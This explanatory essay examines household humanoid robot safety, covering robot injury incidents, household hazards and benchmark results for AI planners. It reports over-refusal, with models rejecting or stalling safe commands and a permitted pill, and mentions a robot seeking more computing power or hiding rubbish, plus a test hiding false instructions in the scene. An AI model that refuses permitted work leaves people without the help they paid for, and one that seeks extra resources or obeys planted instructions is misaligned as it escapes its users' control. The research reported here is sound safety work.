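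Another approach is to make the robot fall straight down. The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged humanoid, 4NE1, that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Its founder, David Reger, told the Journal that if a knee stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. He gave no test results, but most of the fall's 706 joules should go into the floor and the robot's own legs. That would make somebody a metre away much safer, though it might not protect a toddler holding on to the robot's leg.

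*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Agility's latest robot, Digit 5, uses cameras and an onboard NVIDIA chip to detect people, then steers around them, stops or sits down. This could prevent many more injuries than padding does, but only if the robot detects the person, and a child behind a sofa is harder to detect than a worker in a warehouse aisle. Research also seems to be moving towards avoidance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasises sensing and avoiding people, along with flexible mechanisms and control that copes with faults and falls.

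The simplest way to prevent a fall is to replace the legs with wheels. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. "It will not fall," its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal. Qin is selling the robot, and his claim is a strong one for a machine with long arms that may be holding something heavy at full stretch. Still, a wheeled robot normally stops when it loses power, and Brooks also considers such robots inherently safer. Their drawback in a home is that they cannot climb ordinary stairs.

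| Limit | Where it sits | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Low mass | Body | A heavy load |
| Weak motors, light limbs | Body | New parts |
| Padding | Body | Wear, or someone taking it off |
| Low wheeled base | Body | A steep ramp, a stair edge, a heavy load held far out |
| Speed limit | Usually software | A fault, an update or an intruder |
| Limit on grip or push | Usually software and sensors | The same, or a faulty sensor |
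| Stopping for people | Software and sensors | A person the sensors miss |
| Controlled collapse | Mostly software | A total loss of power, a broken joint |

The first premise can rely only on the physical limits of the robot's body. On a full-size humanoid, those limits rule out the forces of a car crash, but they still allow enough force to break a skull. The limits that would make such a robot gentle enough for a nursery are mostly in software.

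### What has happened so far

Machines with little or no intelligence have killed people for decades. In 1979 a machine that fetched parts at a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into its storage rack. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths. Fixed robots accounted for 83% of them, and in 78% the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. Many of these robots are far heavier and stronger than anything sold for a home, so the count is a poor guide to how often a household robot would kill. But the deaths show that a machine repeating one movement can kill a person standing in its path.

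In July 2022, a much weaker machine, a chess-playing robot arm, broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy who was playing against it at a tournament in Moscow. The boy reached for a piece before the arm had finished its move. Video shows the gripper closing on his finger and holding it until adults pulled him free. Sergey Lazarev, then president of the Moscow Chess Federation, confirmed the fracture to the news agency TASS. The robot played chess well but apparently could not tell a finger from a chess piece. A gripper too weak to break a finger would have prevented the injury even if the robot still could not tell them apart.

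Humanoids have mostly hurt people at shows. In June 2026, a video spread of a Unitree G1 performing in a clown wig at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-west China. *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (East Idaho News, 2026) describes the robot throwing punches to music, turning in a circle and kicking a boy, who clutches his chest and sits down. He was not seriously hurt, and his mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to Shanghai Daily, quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). The robot appears to have been performing a set routine, so it could have kicked him without detecting him. The G1 is only about 1.3 m tall, one of the small humanoids that people feel safe standing next to.

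Another child was hit the same year as the boy in Xinjiang. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes a video from March in which a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi province swung its arms as it turned and hit a young boy in the face. The ISO specification gives no safe speed for this kind of contact.

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning its executives about the robots. His complaint, as summarised in the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), alleges that the Figure 02, the model before the one now intended for homes, produced forces in impact tests more than twenty times the human pain threshold and more than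 enough to fracture an adult's skull. It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep, and that Figure removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. News coverage since then has not included a ruling or a settlement, so the allegations remain unproven and the present state of the case is unclear. The alleged force is physically plausible. The ISO force limits for the forehead, hand and chest range from 130 to 280 newtons, depending on the body part and the kind of contact, and twenty times those limits is 2,600 to 5,600 newtons. Skulls have fractured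 within this range in tests on cadavers. But the summary omits which pain threshold Gruendel used and what the robot was doing when it hit the sensor.

In July 2026, the Journal article in Mint reported that humanoid makers knew of nobody their robots had seriously injured or killed. Later cases were similar to the earlier ones. In September, a humanoid in China kicked its engineer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hands. He was not hurt, and Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* notes that neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. After a customer pushed a humanoid in a shop in Saratov, Russia, it moved towards him and appeared to kick. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) warns that the video does not prove the robot decided to attack, since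 its programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could explain the movements.

On October 8 in Medellín, a dancing humanoid hit the Colombian streamer Westcol on the back of the head during a live broadcast. He fell, apparently without serious injury. The robot then smashed a glass display case and also fell. *Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло* (2026) preliminarily attributes the incident to poor perception at close range. The article identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, but Westcol called it T800, which is also the name of a much larger humanoid from another Chinese company, EngineAI, so its weight is uncertain.

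None of these cases led to a reported serious injury, but that is weak evidence of safety because so few humanoids have worked close to people. Agility's robots at one car-parts factory, for example, work inside a plexiglass cage. If 5,000 humanoids each spent a year among people without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as 3 in 5,000 a year, or 60 serious injuries a year among 100,000 robots. The robots are also getting stronger. Unitree released footage of its new H2-X kicking in a car door the day before the robot fell during a kung fu demonstration on October 22 and lost part of a leg.

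## Harm from understanding too little about a home

Deaths at home give little support to the second premise of the bounded-risk argument, that any harm worse than a blow or a fall needs planning. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Usually more than half of such deaths happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning, none of which requires planning. Many of the poisonings are drug overdoses, so the count overstates the harm a robot could add, but a robot that cooks, cleans and tidies around children would work near most of these hazards.

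### Bleach, a blanket and a blueberry

These are contextual hazards, meaning the danger depends on what the objects and people are and what is happening, not only on where the robot is and how hard it pushes. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) mentions three that even a slow, padded robot with weak arms could cause.

In the first, someone tells the robot to clean the bathroom, and it pours bleach into a toilet bowl that already contains an ammonia cleaner. Each product is safe when used alone as directed, but together they give off chloramines, gases that damage the lungs and can kill a person in a small closed room. Lifting a one-litre bottle by 30 cm takes about 3 joules, roughly a hundredth of the energy in a 30 kg robot's fall. A person who makes this mistake usually smells the gas and leaves. Sinha and colleagues point out that software cannot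 reason about a hazard the robot's sensors do not detect. A robot without a gas sensor would therefore keep scrubbing, no matter how good its planner was.

In the second case, the robot picks a blanket up off the floor and leaves it on a space heater. The robot may be back in its charger before the blanket catches fire. Lifting the blanket takes about 10 joules, but a 1,500-watt heater gives off 1,500 joules every second, twice the energy of the 80 kg robot's fall. A kilogram of cotton releases about 17 million joules when it burns completely, as much as 24,000 such falls.

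In the third case, which involves the least force, the robot hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The berry weighs a gram or two, so lifting it takes about a ten-thousandth of the 140 newtons that the ISO specification allows against a trapped hand. But a blueberry can block an infant's windpipe, and brain damage can begin after about four minutes without oxygen. An older child could eat the same berry safely, so measuring the berry and the robot would not reveal the danger.

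In all three accidents, the robot stays within every limit on force and speed. The energy or poison is already in the house, and the robot only has to release it. Even a robot vacuum could push a fallen blanket against a heater. The physical envelope covers only harm by contact, so it doesn't usefully limit what the robot can set off. The second premise is therefore false as stated, though it holds in a narrower form, since a robot does need a planner to harm someone who runs away or fights back.

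### A taxonomy, and a spectrum within it

Sinha and colleagues sort the dangers of general-purpose robots into three groups:

- **Contextual hazards** come from the robot's surroundings. The group includes falls and collisions, which the paper calls physical safety, as well as the bleach, the blanket and the blueberry, which it calls semantic safety because they depend on what things mean.
- **Misalignment** is behaviour that goes against what people want or value, even though the user meant well. It ranges from a robot that crushes a bag of chips while picking it up to one that sweeps rubbish under the rug or seeks more computing power to finish a hard task.
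- **Adversarial actors** are people who misuse the robot or break into it.

Only some of the cases in the second and third groups involve a robot that plans to hurt someone, and none in the first group require one.

The term "semantic safety" comes from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), where it refers to the many common-sense rules that nobody can list in full, such as carrying a wine glass upright. For physical safety, such as preventing the fall, an engineer can define a set of forbidden positions, speeds and forces, and sometimes prove that the controller never lets the robot enter it. The bleach is a harder problem because she can't write down every forbidden combination of objects in a house.

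Sinha and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two kinds of safety have no clear boundary. They place hazards on a spectrum according to how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. A fall is near one end, since the robot mainly needs to know where people are and the harm comes within about a second, while the blanket is near the other end.

| Accident | What the robot would have to know | Time from mistake to harm |
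|---|---|---|
| Falling onto somebody | Where the person is | About a second |
| Dragging a pitcher off a table by a lamp cord | That the cord is caught on the handle | About a second |
| Mixing bleach and ammonia | What is already in the bowl | Seconds to minutes |
| Giving an infant a blueberry | The child's age, and how infants choke | Minutes |
| Leaving a blanket on a heater | That the heater is on or will come on | Minutes to hours |
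| Giving a second sleeping pill | That somebody already gave one tonight | Hours |

The lamp cord example comes from Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, and it shows that the two axes can vary independently. The robot's arm never touches the pitcher, so a collision check would pass the movement, yet the glass breaks immediately. This is also why engineers cannot simply assign the falls to one team and the blueberries to another. Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single set of methods could cover the whole spectrum.

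### Recognising a hazard

Researchers have tested models' understanding of household danger at three levels: recognising a hazard, planning a chore around it, and moving a robot arm safely. Most comparisons between small and large models test hazard recognition.

Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, generated questions from hospital injury reports and from photographs they had edited to add a danger, such as a chainsaw on a table. The questions tested whether a model could recognize an undesirable instruction. With a list of written safety rules in the prompt, the best configuration's answers matched people's 84.3% of the time. In the follow-up by Jindal and colleagues, three of the strongest models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury from a written description with an average accuracy of 92.3%. A robot gets its information from cameras rather than written descriptions,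 and the models did worse with video. GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 40% and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27%.

Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models of the kind suited to a robot generally scored lower, but not always in order of size. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the injury, while the even smaller GPT-5 nano was only 5% less accurate. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) found that scores rose more steadily with size, and that models struggled to identify most hazards from images alone. When the researchers added written information about the objects, the best closed model identified 40% more hazards on average, so some apparent failures of judgement are failures of perception.

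*HomeGuard* (2026), however, describes a model with 4 billion parameters, smaller than the 7-billion-parameter network that Figure ran on board in its first Helix. After being trained specifically to identify risks in household scenes, the model found 90% of them and did better than much larger general models. Its developers created the test, so the result probably overstates its accuracy. Still, a robot with a modest computer might be able to run a good hazard detector even if it can't run a good planner.

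### Planning a chore around the hazards

It is easier to recognise that a metal spoon should not go in a microwave than to remember to check for one 15 steps into making breakfast. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in nine language models. In the first part, the models judged 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe. In the second, they planned 243 chores in simulated homes with an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards, such as expired food or a dirty knife. A text-based simulator carried out each plan and checked for hazards before every step and at the end. The models received a full written description of the home, so errors in visual perception could not explain their mistakes.

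The results below are for models given two examples of ordinary chores and no safety guidance. The last column is the share of chores that were both complete and safe, divided by the share that were complete.

| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Chores completed | Chores free of hazards | Completed chores that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 93% | 37% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 75% | 60% | 27% | 27% |
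| Qwen3, 32 billion | 93% | 56% | 28% | 28% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 68% | 21% | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65% | 30% | 37% | 40% |

The two smallest models are about the size of those that home robots already run. They were poor at judging single actions, where guessing would score 50%, but their chores were free of hazards about as often as those of the far more capable Gemini. They failed at most of the chores, which probably kept them from reaching hazardous steps such as starting the microwave with a spoon inside. The chores they did finish may also have been the easy ones.

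A gap opened between the models when Farag and colleagues showed them examples of safe plans, gave them written safety guidelines and had them check their own plans. Gemini avoided every hazard in 85% of chores and the 4-billion-parameter model in 59%. Larger models seem to use much of their safety knowledge only when prompted to.

Farag and colleagues count an open cabinet or a dirty plate as a hazard, so most of the failures in these figures would not send anyone to hospital. But the three leading models were not reliably better on the more serious hazards. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered about 15% of the hazards in the second most serious of four classes, which includes running a microwave with a sponge in it.

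### Moving an arm

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, put newer models in direct control of a robot arm. Their test, RoboRisk, has 92 chores in simulation and 13 on a real arm at a table. The chores fall into five groups. In the first, the order itself is unsafe, such as putting a plastic bag in a baby's crib. In the second, the order is safe but the obvious way to carry it out isn't, such as moving a cup of water to its coaster over a laptop that lies between them. The third adds a surprise, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket while the robot is holding a dumbbell over the basket. The fourth hides a false instruction in the scene. In the fifth, the risk depends on something that happened earlier, such as a pan having just been on the heat.

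| Model | Harmful runs in simulation | Harmful runs on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 |

Zhu and colleagues reached all six models over the internet, so none of these results comes from a planner running on the robot itself. They counted potential harm, so carrying milk over a power strip counted even if none spilled. They ran each real chore only once, using silicone knives and an electric candle. The difference between 2 and 5 harmful runs could easily be luck, though the difference between 2 and 10 probably isn't.

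The weaker models caused harm through both poor judgement and clumsy movement, and the 61% figure includes both. When the order itself was unsafe, GPT-6 Luna did harm in 83% of simulated runs, compared with 11% for Astra and 2% for Argon. Luna also moved clumsily, knocking things over and hitting people in simulation. In early trials on the real arm, it moved so unpredictably that the researchers left it out of that part of the study.

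Luna often failed to pick up the object, and Zhu and colleagues then restarted the run with the object already in the gripper. This was reasonable in a safety test, but it matters for the bounded-risk argument because it removed a protection that a real kitchen would have had, since a robot that cannot grasp a plastic bag cannot put one in a crib. A maker that improved only the robot's grip would also remove that protection.

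Even the best models did badly at choosing a safe route. Argon did harm in 22% of the runs in the second group and Astra in 32%, although both usually refused plainly unsafe orders. When Zhu and colleagues added written safety rules and a second model to check each step, Astra's overall rate of harm in simulation fell from 11% to zero and Luna's from 61% to 13%. More harm remained with Luna, the weaker planner, which proposed more unsafe actions and sometimes ignored the rules.

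### Why danger need not rise with intelligence

The tests suggest that a more intelligent robot would have fewer accidents per chore attempted, at least if somebody reminds it about safety, but they don't show that it would have fewer accidents per year. With the safety reminders in CAPSafe, Gemini left a hazard in about 15 of every 100 chores and the 4-billion-parameter model in 41. But Gemini also completed about four times as many chores, and an owner might trust it with more work. If it were given 300 chores instead of 100, it would leave a hazard in about 46 of them, more than the smaller model's 41. Tsai and colleagues make the broader point that greater capability can lead a robot into more hazardous situations without showing that its safeguards work there.

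Accidents may therefore be most common with robots of middling ability. An arm on a timer cannot unscrew a bottle of bleach. A somewhat better robot can open the bottle and pour, but does not check what is in the bowl. A much better one checks both the bottle and the bowl, and does not pour. Current home robots seem closest to the second. Figure's robots completed 56% of whole chores in unfamiliar homes, which is often enough for an owner to start relying on them. Nobody has measured how accident rates change across the full range of ability, though, and the pattern would depend on how quickly owners give robots riskier work.

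Sinha and colleagues argue that opportunities for deliberate misuse grow with a robot's skills, since a robot that can use a drill and unlock a door is more useful to somebody with bad intentions. A capable planner can also keep going when the victim resists. They haven't measured this effect, and Luna's results complicate the argument. A weak model is easier to misuse in simple ways because it doesn't recognise that an order is harmful. For example, one of the orders in RoboRisk is to put a lighter in a child's lunchbox, and a weak robot would be more likely to obey it than a strong one. The strong robot is more dangerous only if somebody gets past its refusals or if it has a harmful aim of its own.

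### Keeping the robot away from stoves, blades and chemicals

A defender of the bounded-risk argument can reply that a robot that doesn't understand stoves should not go near them. 1X has partly done this, since NEO will not cook at first. An owner could also lock the cupboard under the sink, which works whatever software the robot runs.

A strict version of this rule would ban or restrict two of the chores that makers advertise most, loading a dishwasher and doing the laundry, because both involve detergent and the first also involves knives. It would also miss many of the hazards that don't involve stoves, blades or chemicals, such as a blanket, a blueberry, a plastic bag, or a lamp with its cord round a pitcher.

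Software can be more selective by judging each command instead of banning a class of objects, but it can also hold up safe commands. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 230 commands, of which 83 were safe, 100 unsafe and the rest ambiguous. GPT-4o, an older general model, allowed none of the unsafe commands but only 43 of the safe ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash allowed only 10 of the safe ones. Both models responded to most of the other safe commands with requests for clarification, even when told to fetch a towel from a shelf. Two earlier systems that check commands against rules allowed 71 and 62 of the safe commands, but also 26 and 39 of the unsafe ones.

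The researchers' own system, SafeGate, did much better. A language model lists the possible hazards for the task, the room and the person, and fixed rules then determine whether the system allows the command, asks a question or refuses. SafeGate allowed 77 of the 83 safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. It ran on GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the structure around the model, not from a more intelligent model. However, it asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues also wrote the test, and a real home would contain hazards they did not think of.

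Caution makes a robot least useful when people are close by, which in a home is most of the time. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with a real robot arm, four of the five models would not move a cleaver past a mannequin's hand or give the mannequin a small knife. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started the task at once. In simulation, Astra and Sol refused to put even the first sleeping pill, which was permitted, into a grandmother's milk. Such refusals prevent some terrible accidents, but someone who buys a robot because her hands no longer work well would lose much of the help she paid for.

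A robot can also refuse a chore too late to stop safely. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a chore may still be holding something. If its software classifies carrying a pan of hot oil as unsafe when the robot is already halfway across the kitchen, the robot still has to find somewhere to put the pan down, away from the edge of the counter and out of a child's reach.

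## What the robot's own computer can and cannot run

All the models in the RoboRisk tests ran in data centres. A robot that does its own planning can use only a model that its onboard computer can hold and run fast enough. The third premise of the bounded-risk argument is that such a model plans badly. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) come close to stating this premise in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that robot makers start from hardware they can afford and then build a model to fit it, so intelligence becomes "something you ration against latency and unit economics". Latency is the delay between seeing something and acting on it.

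### The computers that robots carry

Many recent humanoids carry an NVIDIA Jetson, a computer small enough to hold in one hand. NEO has a Jetson Thor, the most powerful model. So does a research version of Unitree's nearly six-foot H2, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026).

Smaller robots often have much less computing power. Unitree lists only an ordinary eight-core processor for the $13,500 base version of the G1, the model that kicked a boy in Xinjiang. According to the distributor Weston Robot, the research version has a closed computer that operates the robot and a Jetson Orin NX for the owner's programs. *Cutting the Cord* (Shaw, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed mobile robot built for less than $1,300 around a Jetson Orin Nano. The robot maps its surroundings and handles objects without any outside computer.

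The table uses NVIDIA's specifications for the Orin models and its January 2026 data sheet for Thor. Memory bandwidth is how much data the processor can read from memory each second.

| Computer | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W |
| Orin NX | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W |
| Thor T4000 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W |
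| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W |

These computers take a noticeable share of a robot's battery. 1X says NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts four hours, so the robot uses about 210 watts on average. A Thor T5000 would account for between 19% and 62% of that, depending on its power setting. If 1X assumed the lowest setting, running the computer at its highest would cut the battery life to about two hours and 50 minutes. The G1's battery holds 421 watt-hours, according to *G1 Brochure EN 2025.4.2* (2025), and lasts about two hours, so the G1 also averages about 210 watts. An Orin NX would use 5% to 19% of that.

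A household robot cannot simply carry a data-centre processor instead. Chiam and colleagues put the power draw of one such chip at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and note that it needs liquid cooling. The chip would drain NEO's battery in about 40 minutes, even if the robot stayed still.

### Two limits: memory and bandwidth

A model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, have to fit in the computer's memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, 7 billion weights take up 3.5 GB. Even the Orin Nano can hold that, with some room left for camera images and the text the model is working on.

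The other limit is speed. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the processor has to read every weight that the model uses. The fastest possible rate is therefore:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The 7-billion-parameter model can generate at most 78 tokens a second on Thor (273 ÷ 3.5) and 29 on the Orin Nano. In the about four seconds between actions in Figure's dishwasher demonstration, Thor could generate at most 310 tokens, or roughly 230 words of reasoning about what to do next.

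The largest open models use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 525 GB, but the computer reads only 24.5 GB of them per token. Thor's memory bandwidth would allow 11 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for planning, but the weights need four times as much memory as Thor has.

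| Model, at 4 bits per weight | Storage | Read per token | Most tokens per second on Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 78 |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 182 |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | 16 GB | 17 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 35 GB | 8 |
| 1.05 trillion, 49 billion active | 525 GB | 24.5 GB | Does not fit (11 if it did) |

Real systems usually fall short of these rates. NVIDIA reports 9 tokens a second for a 9-billion-parameter model on an Orin Nano, where the formula allows about 23 at 4 bits per weight. But software can also produce more tokens each time the processor reads the weights. If eight requests arrive together, the processor can use each weight for all eight before fetching the next, and NVIDIA's figures for one family of models on Thor show total tokens per second rising about fivefold. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses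 the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. Neither method reduces the memory the weights need.

A comparison of two generations of Jetson supports the formula. Thor has up to 7.5 times the computing power of AGX Orin but only a third more bandwidth. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter language model ran 1.34 times as fast on Thor as on Orin, almost exactly the ratio of their bandwidths. However, two 32-billion-parameter models ran nearly five times as fast, so better software and number formats matter too. An inspector would learn more about what a robot can run from its memory and bandwidth than from its advertised computing power.

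### A model that fits may still be too slow, or slow enough to be useful

Models that control a robot's movements must run fast enough to respond to its surroundings, and what limits their speed varies between models. In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action (VLA) model on Orin and Thor spent up to 75% of its time generating actions, a stage limited by memory bandwidth. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives an example of this limit in a model for docking rovers. In its calculation, Thor can do slightly more arithmetic per second than a desktop graphics card, the RTX 5090, but has less than a sixth of the bandwidth. The estimated minimum time for one decision is 108 milliseconds on the card and 340 on Thor. The card actually took 225 milliseconds,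 so Thor would probably also need much longer than its estimated minimum.

Chiam and colleagues think that arithmetic is often a tighter limit than memory. Their main example is DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that generates a short video of what should happen next and works out the movement from it. At 4 bits, its weights would take up only 7 GB, yet it needs two large data-centre processors to make about seven predictions a second. Chiam and colleagues estimate that this is around twenty times the computing a Thor can do. On a Thor, each prediction would take about three seconds and supply 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would stand still almost half the time.

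These findings are compatible because generating video takes much more arithmetic than running an ordinary VLA. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) concludes that once engineers have optimised the software, no single resource limits a VLA. Robots' computers need bandwidth and a fast general-purpose processor more than peak computing power.

A planner may be able to run much more slowly than a movement policy. Thor's developer kit comes with a one-terabyte drive, which could store the 525 GB model that does not fit in memory. The drive's connection allows roughly 15 GB a second, so if the computer fetched the active weights from the drive for each token, the model would produce a token about every one and a half seconds. That is too slow for catching a falling glass, but a robot left on its charger for eight hours could write nearly 20,000 tokens, or about 14,000 words.

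This is only a calculation, and real drives are slower. Someone would also have to load the model, and downloading 525 GB takes nearly 12 hours on a 100-megabit connection. Still, the calculation weakens the third premise. Memory and bandwidth limit how quickly a robot can plan, but only indirectly how well. A robot must replan quickly to follow someone who runs from room to room, but it can plan slowly when deciding to leave a blanket on a heater the next night.

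### What models of this size can do

Models small enough to run on board are already among the leading robot policies. Most of the leading robot models have 5 to 14 billion parameters, according to Chiam and colleagues, while the largest language models have trillions. In Figure's videos, a robot running Helix 02 on its own computer unscrews a bottle cap, picks a single pill out of an organiser and pushes exactly 5 ml out of a syringe. Figure gives no success rates for these tasks, but they matter for safety because a robot that can handle one pill can also give somebody the wrong one. In another demonstration, a two-armed robot from the German company Franka Robotics used NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, running on a Thor, to turn camera images into movement without a script for the task.

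Some robots don't use all the computing power they carry. An early version of Redwood, the model 1X built to move NEO, had about 160 million parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill 0.25% of a Thor T5000's memory. The robot's abilities depended much more on its training than on its computer, and 1X could install a model many times larger without changing the hardware.

Planners of this size are weaker, though how much weaker depends on the task. In Farag and colleagues' simulated homes, even the 72-billion-parameter model completed far fewer chores than Gemini 3 Pro. The smaller model would fit in a Thor T5000 at 4 bits, but could generate at most about eight tokens a second. It belongs to an older family of models, so a robot in late 2026 could carry a better one.

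*Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models overall by a year or less on several general tests. Such cards usually have 24 to 32 GB of memory, so Thor can hold the same models, though it runs them more slowly. If the pattern still holds, a household robot could now run a planner onboard that does about as well on those tests as the leading models of autumn 2025. But the tests are mostly exam questions and conversations, so a model could do well on them and still fail to notice a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove.

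### The same computer, a year later

A robot's memory and bandwidth stay the same after sale, but what they can support improves in several ways.

Compression stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the larger network in Figure's first Helix would shrink from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy. Steps limited by bandwidth could then run up to four times as fast. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one. Maheshwari's speed tests include a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1.

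Engineers can also redesign the model. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that runs 32 times a second on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090. It uses less than 1 GB of memory, which would fit even on an Orin Nano. The RTX 4090 has almost four times Thor's memory bandwidth, so Thor might run the policy about nine times a second if bandwidth were the only limit. The reported speed excludes the time needed to prepare the camera images.

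Estimates of the overall pace of improvement vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Researchers at Tsinghua University fitted a "densing law" to 29 open language models. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) restates it as capability per parameter doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, capability per parameter would grow twelvefold in one year and about 155-fold in two. After two years, a 7-billion-parameter model could match one of today's trillion-parameter models. The gain over five years would be nearly 300,000-fold, which is hard to believe. The law describes a recent trend and is a poor basis for predicting progress over a robot's whole life.

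Epoch AI's comparison is less dramatic, since it implies that models on small hardware catch up with the frontier within about a year. Prices are another indirect measure. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or halved every seven months or faster. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers can also lower prices, so not all of this drop came from better models.

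Newer models may know hardly any more facts than older models of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on questions of fact. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The densing law predicted a rise ten times as large. According to the paper, reasoning per parameter has improved, but factual knowledge per parameter has not.

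If this is right, a small planner may become good at planning a sequence of steps without storing facts such as which houseplants are poisonous or which medicines are dangerous together. A robot could look up some of these facts in a database on its own drive if its planner detected the need. Missing facts would therefore lower a planner's exam scores much more than they would reduce accidents, and they would barely hinder an attacker who supplied the facts himself.

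None of these estimates measures robots completing chores. Chiam and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models will help robots as much as they have helped chatbots, because data from real robots is scarce. How fast home robots will improve on fixed hardware is even less certain than the figures for language models suggest.

### How a weak computer can make a robot more dangerous

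Limiting a robot's computer, as RAND proposes for capabilities a job does not need, may make deliberate harm harder but accidents more likely, partly because the robot would see less detail. To save time, a robot model turns each image into a small number of tokens before interpreting it. In *VLA-HWBench*'s tests, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 took in only 156 tokens at a time. If a robot reduced one of NEO's 8.85-megapixel images to that many, each token would summarise about 57,000 pixels. The robot would still be able to detect a person, but it might miss a blueberry on a patterned rug. 1X does not publish how much detail NEO keeps.

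The robot also reacts more slowly. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) measured π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, at 127 milliseconds per decision on Thor and 310 on Orin. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a robot would travel 18 cm between decisions on Thor and 43 cm on Orin. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts an earlier model, π0, at 19 decisions per second on Thor, still below the frame rate of most cameras.

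A late decision may also be wrong by the time the robot acts on it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that people and objects keep moving while the computer works, so a correctly chosen target can go out of date. If a robot misses a cup, its estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, its grip may have been unsuitable, or it may have moved too late, and we cannot tell which from the miss alone.

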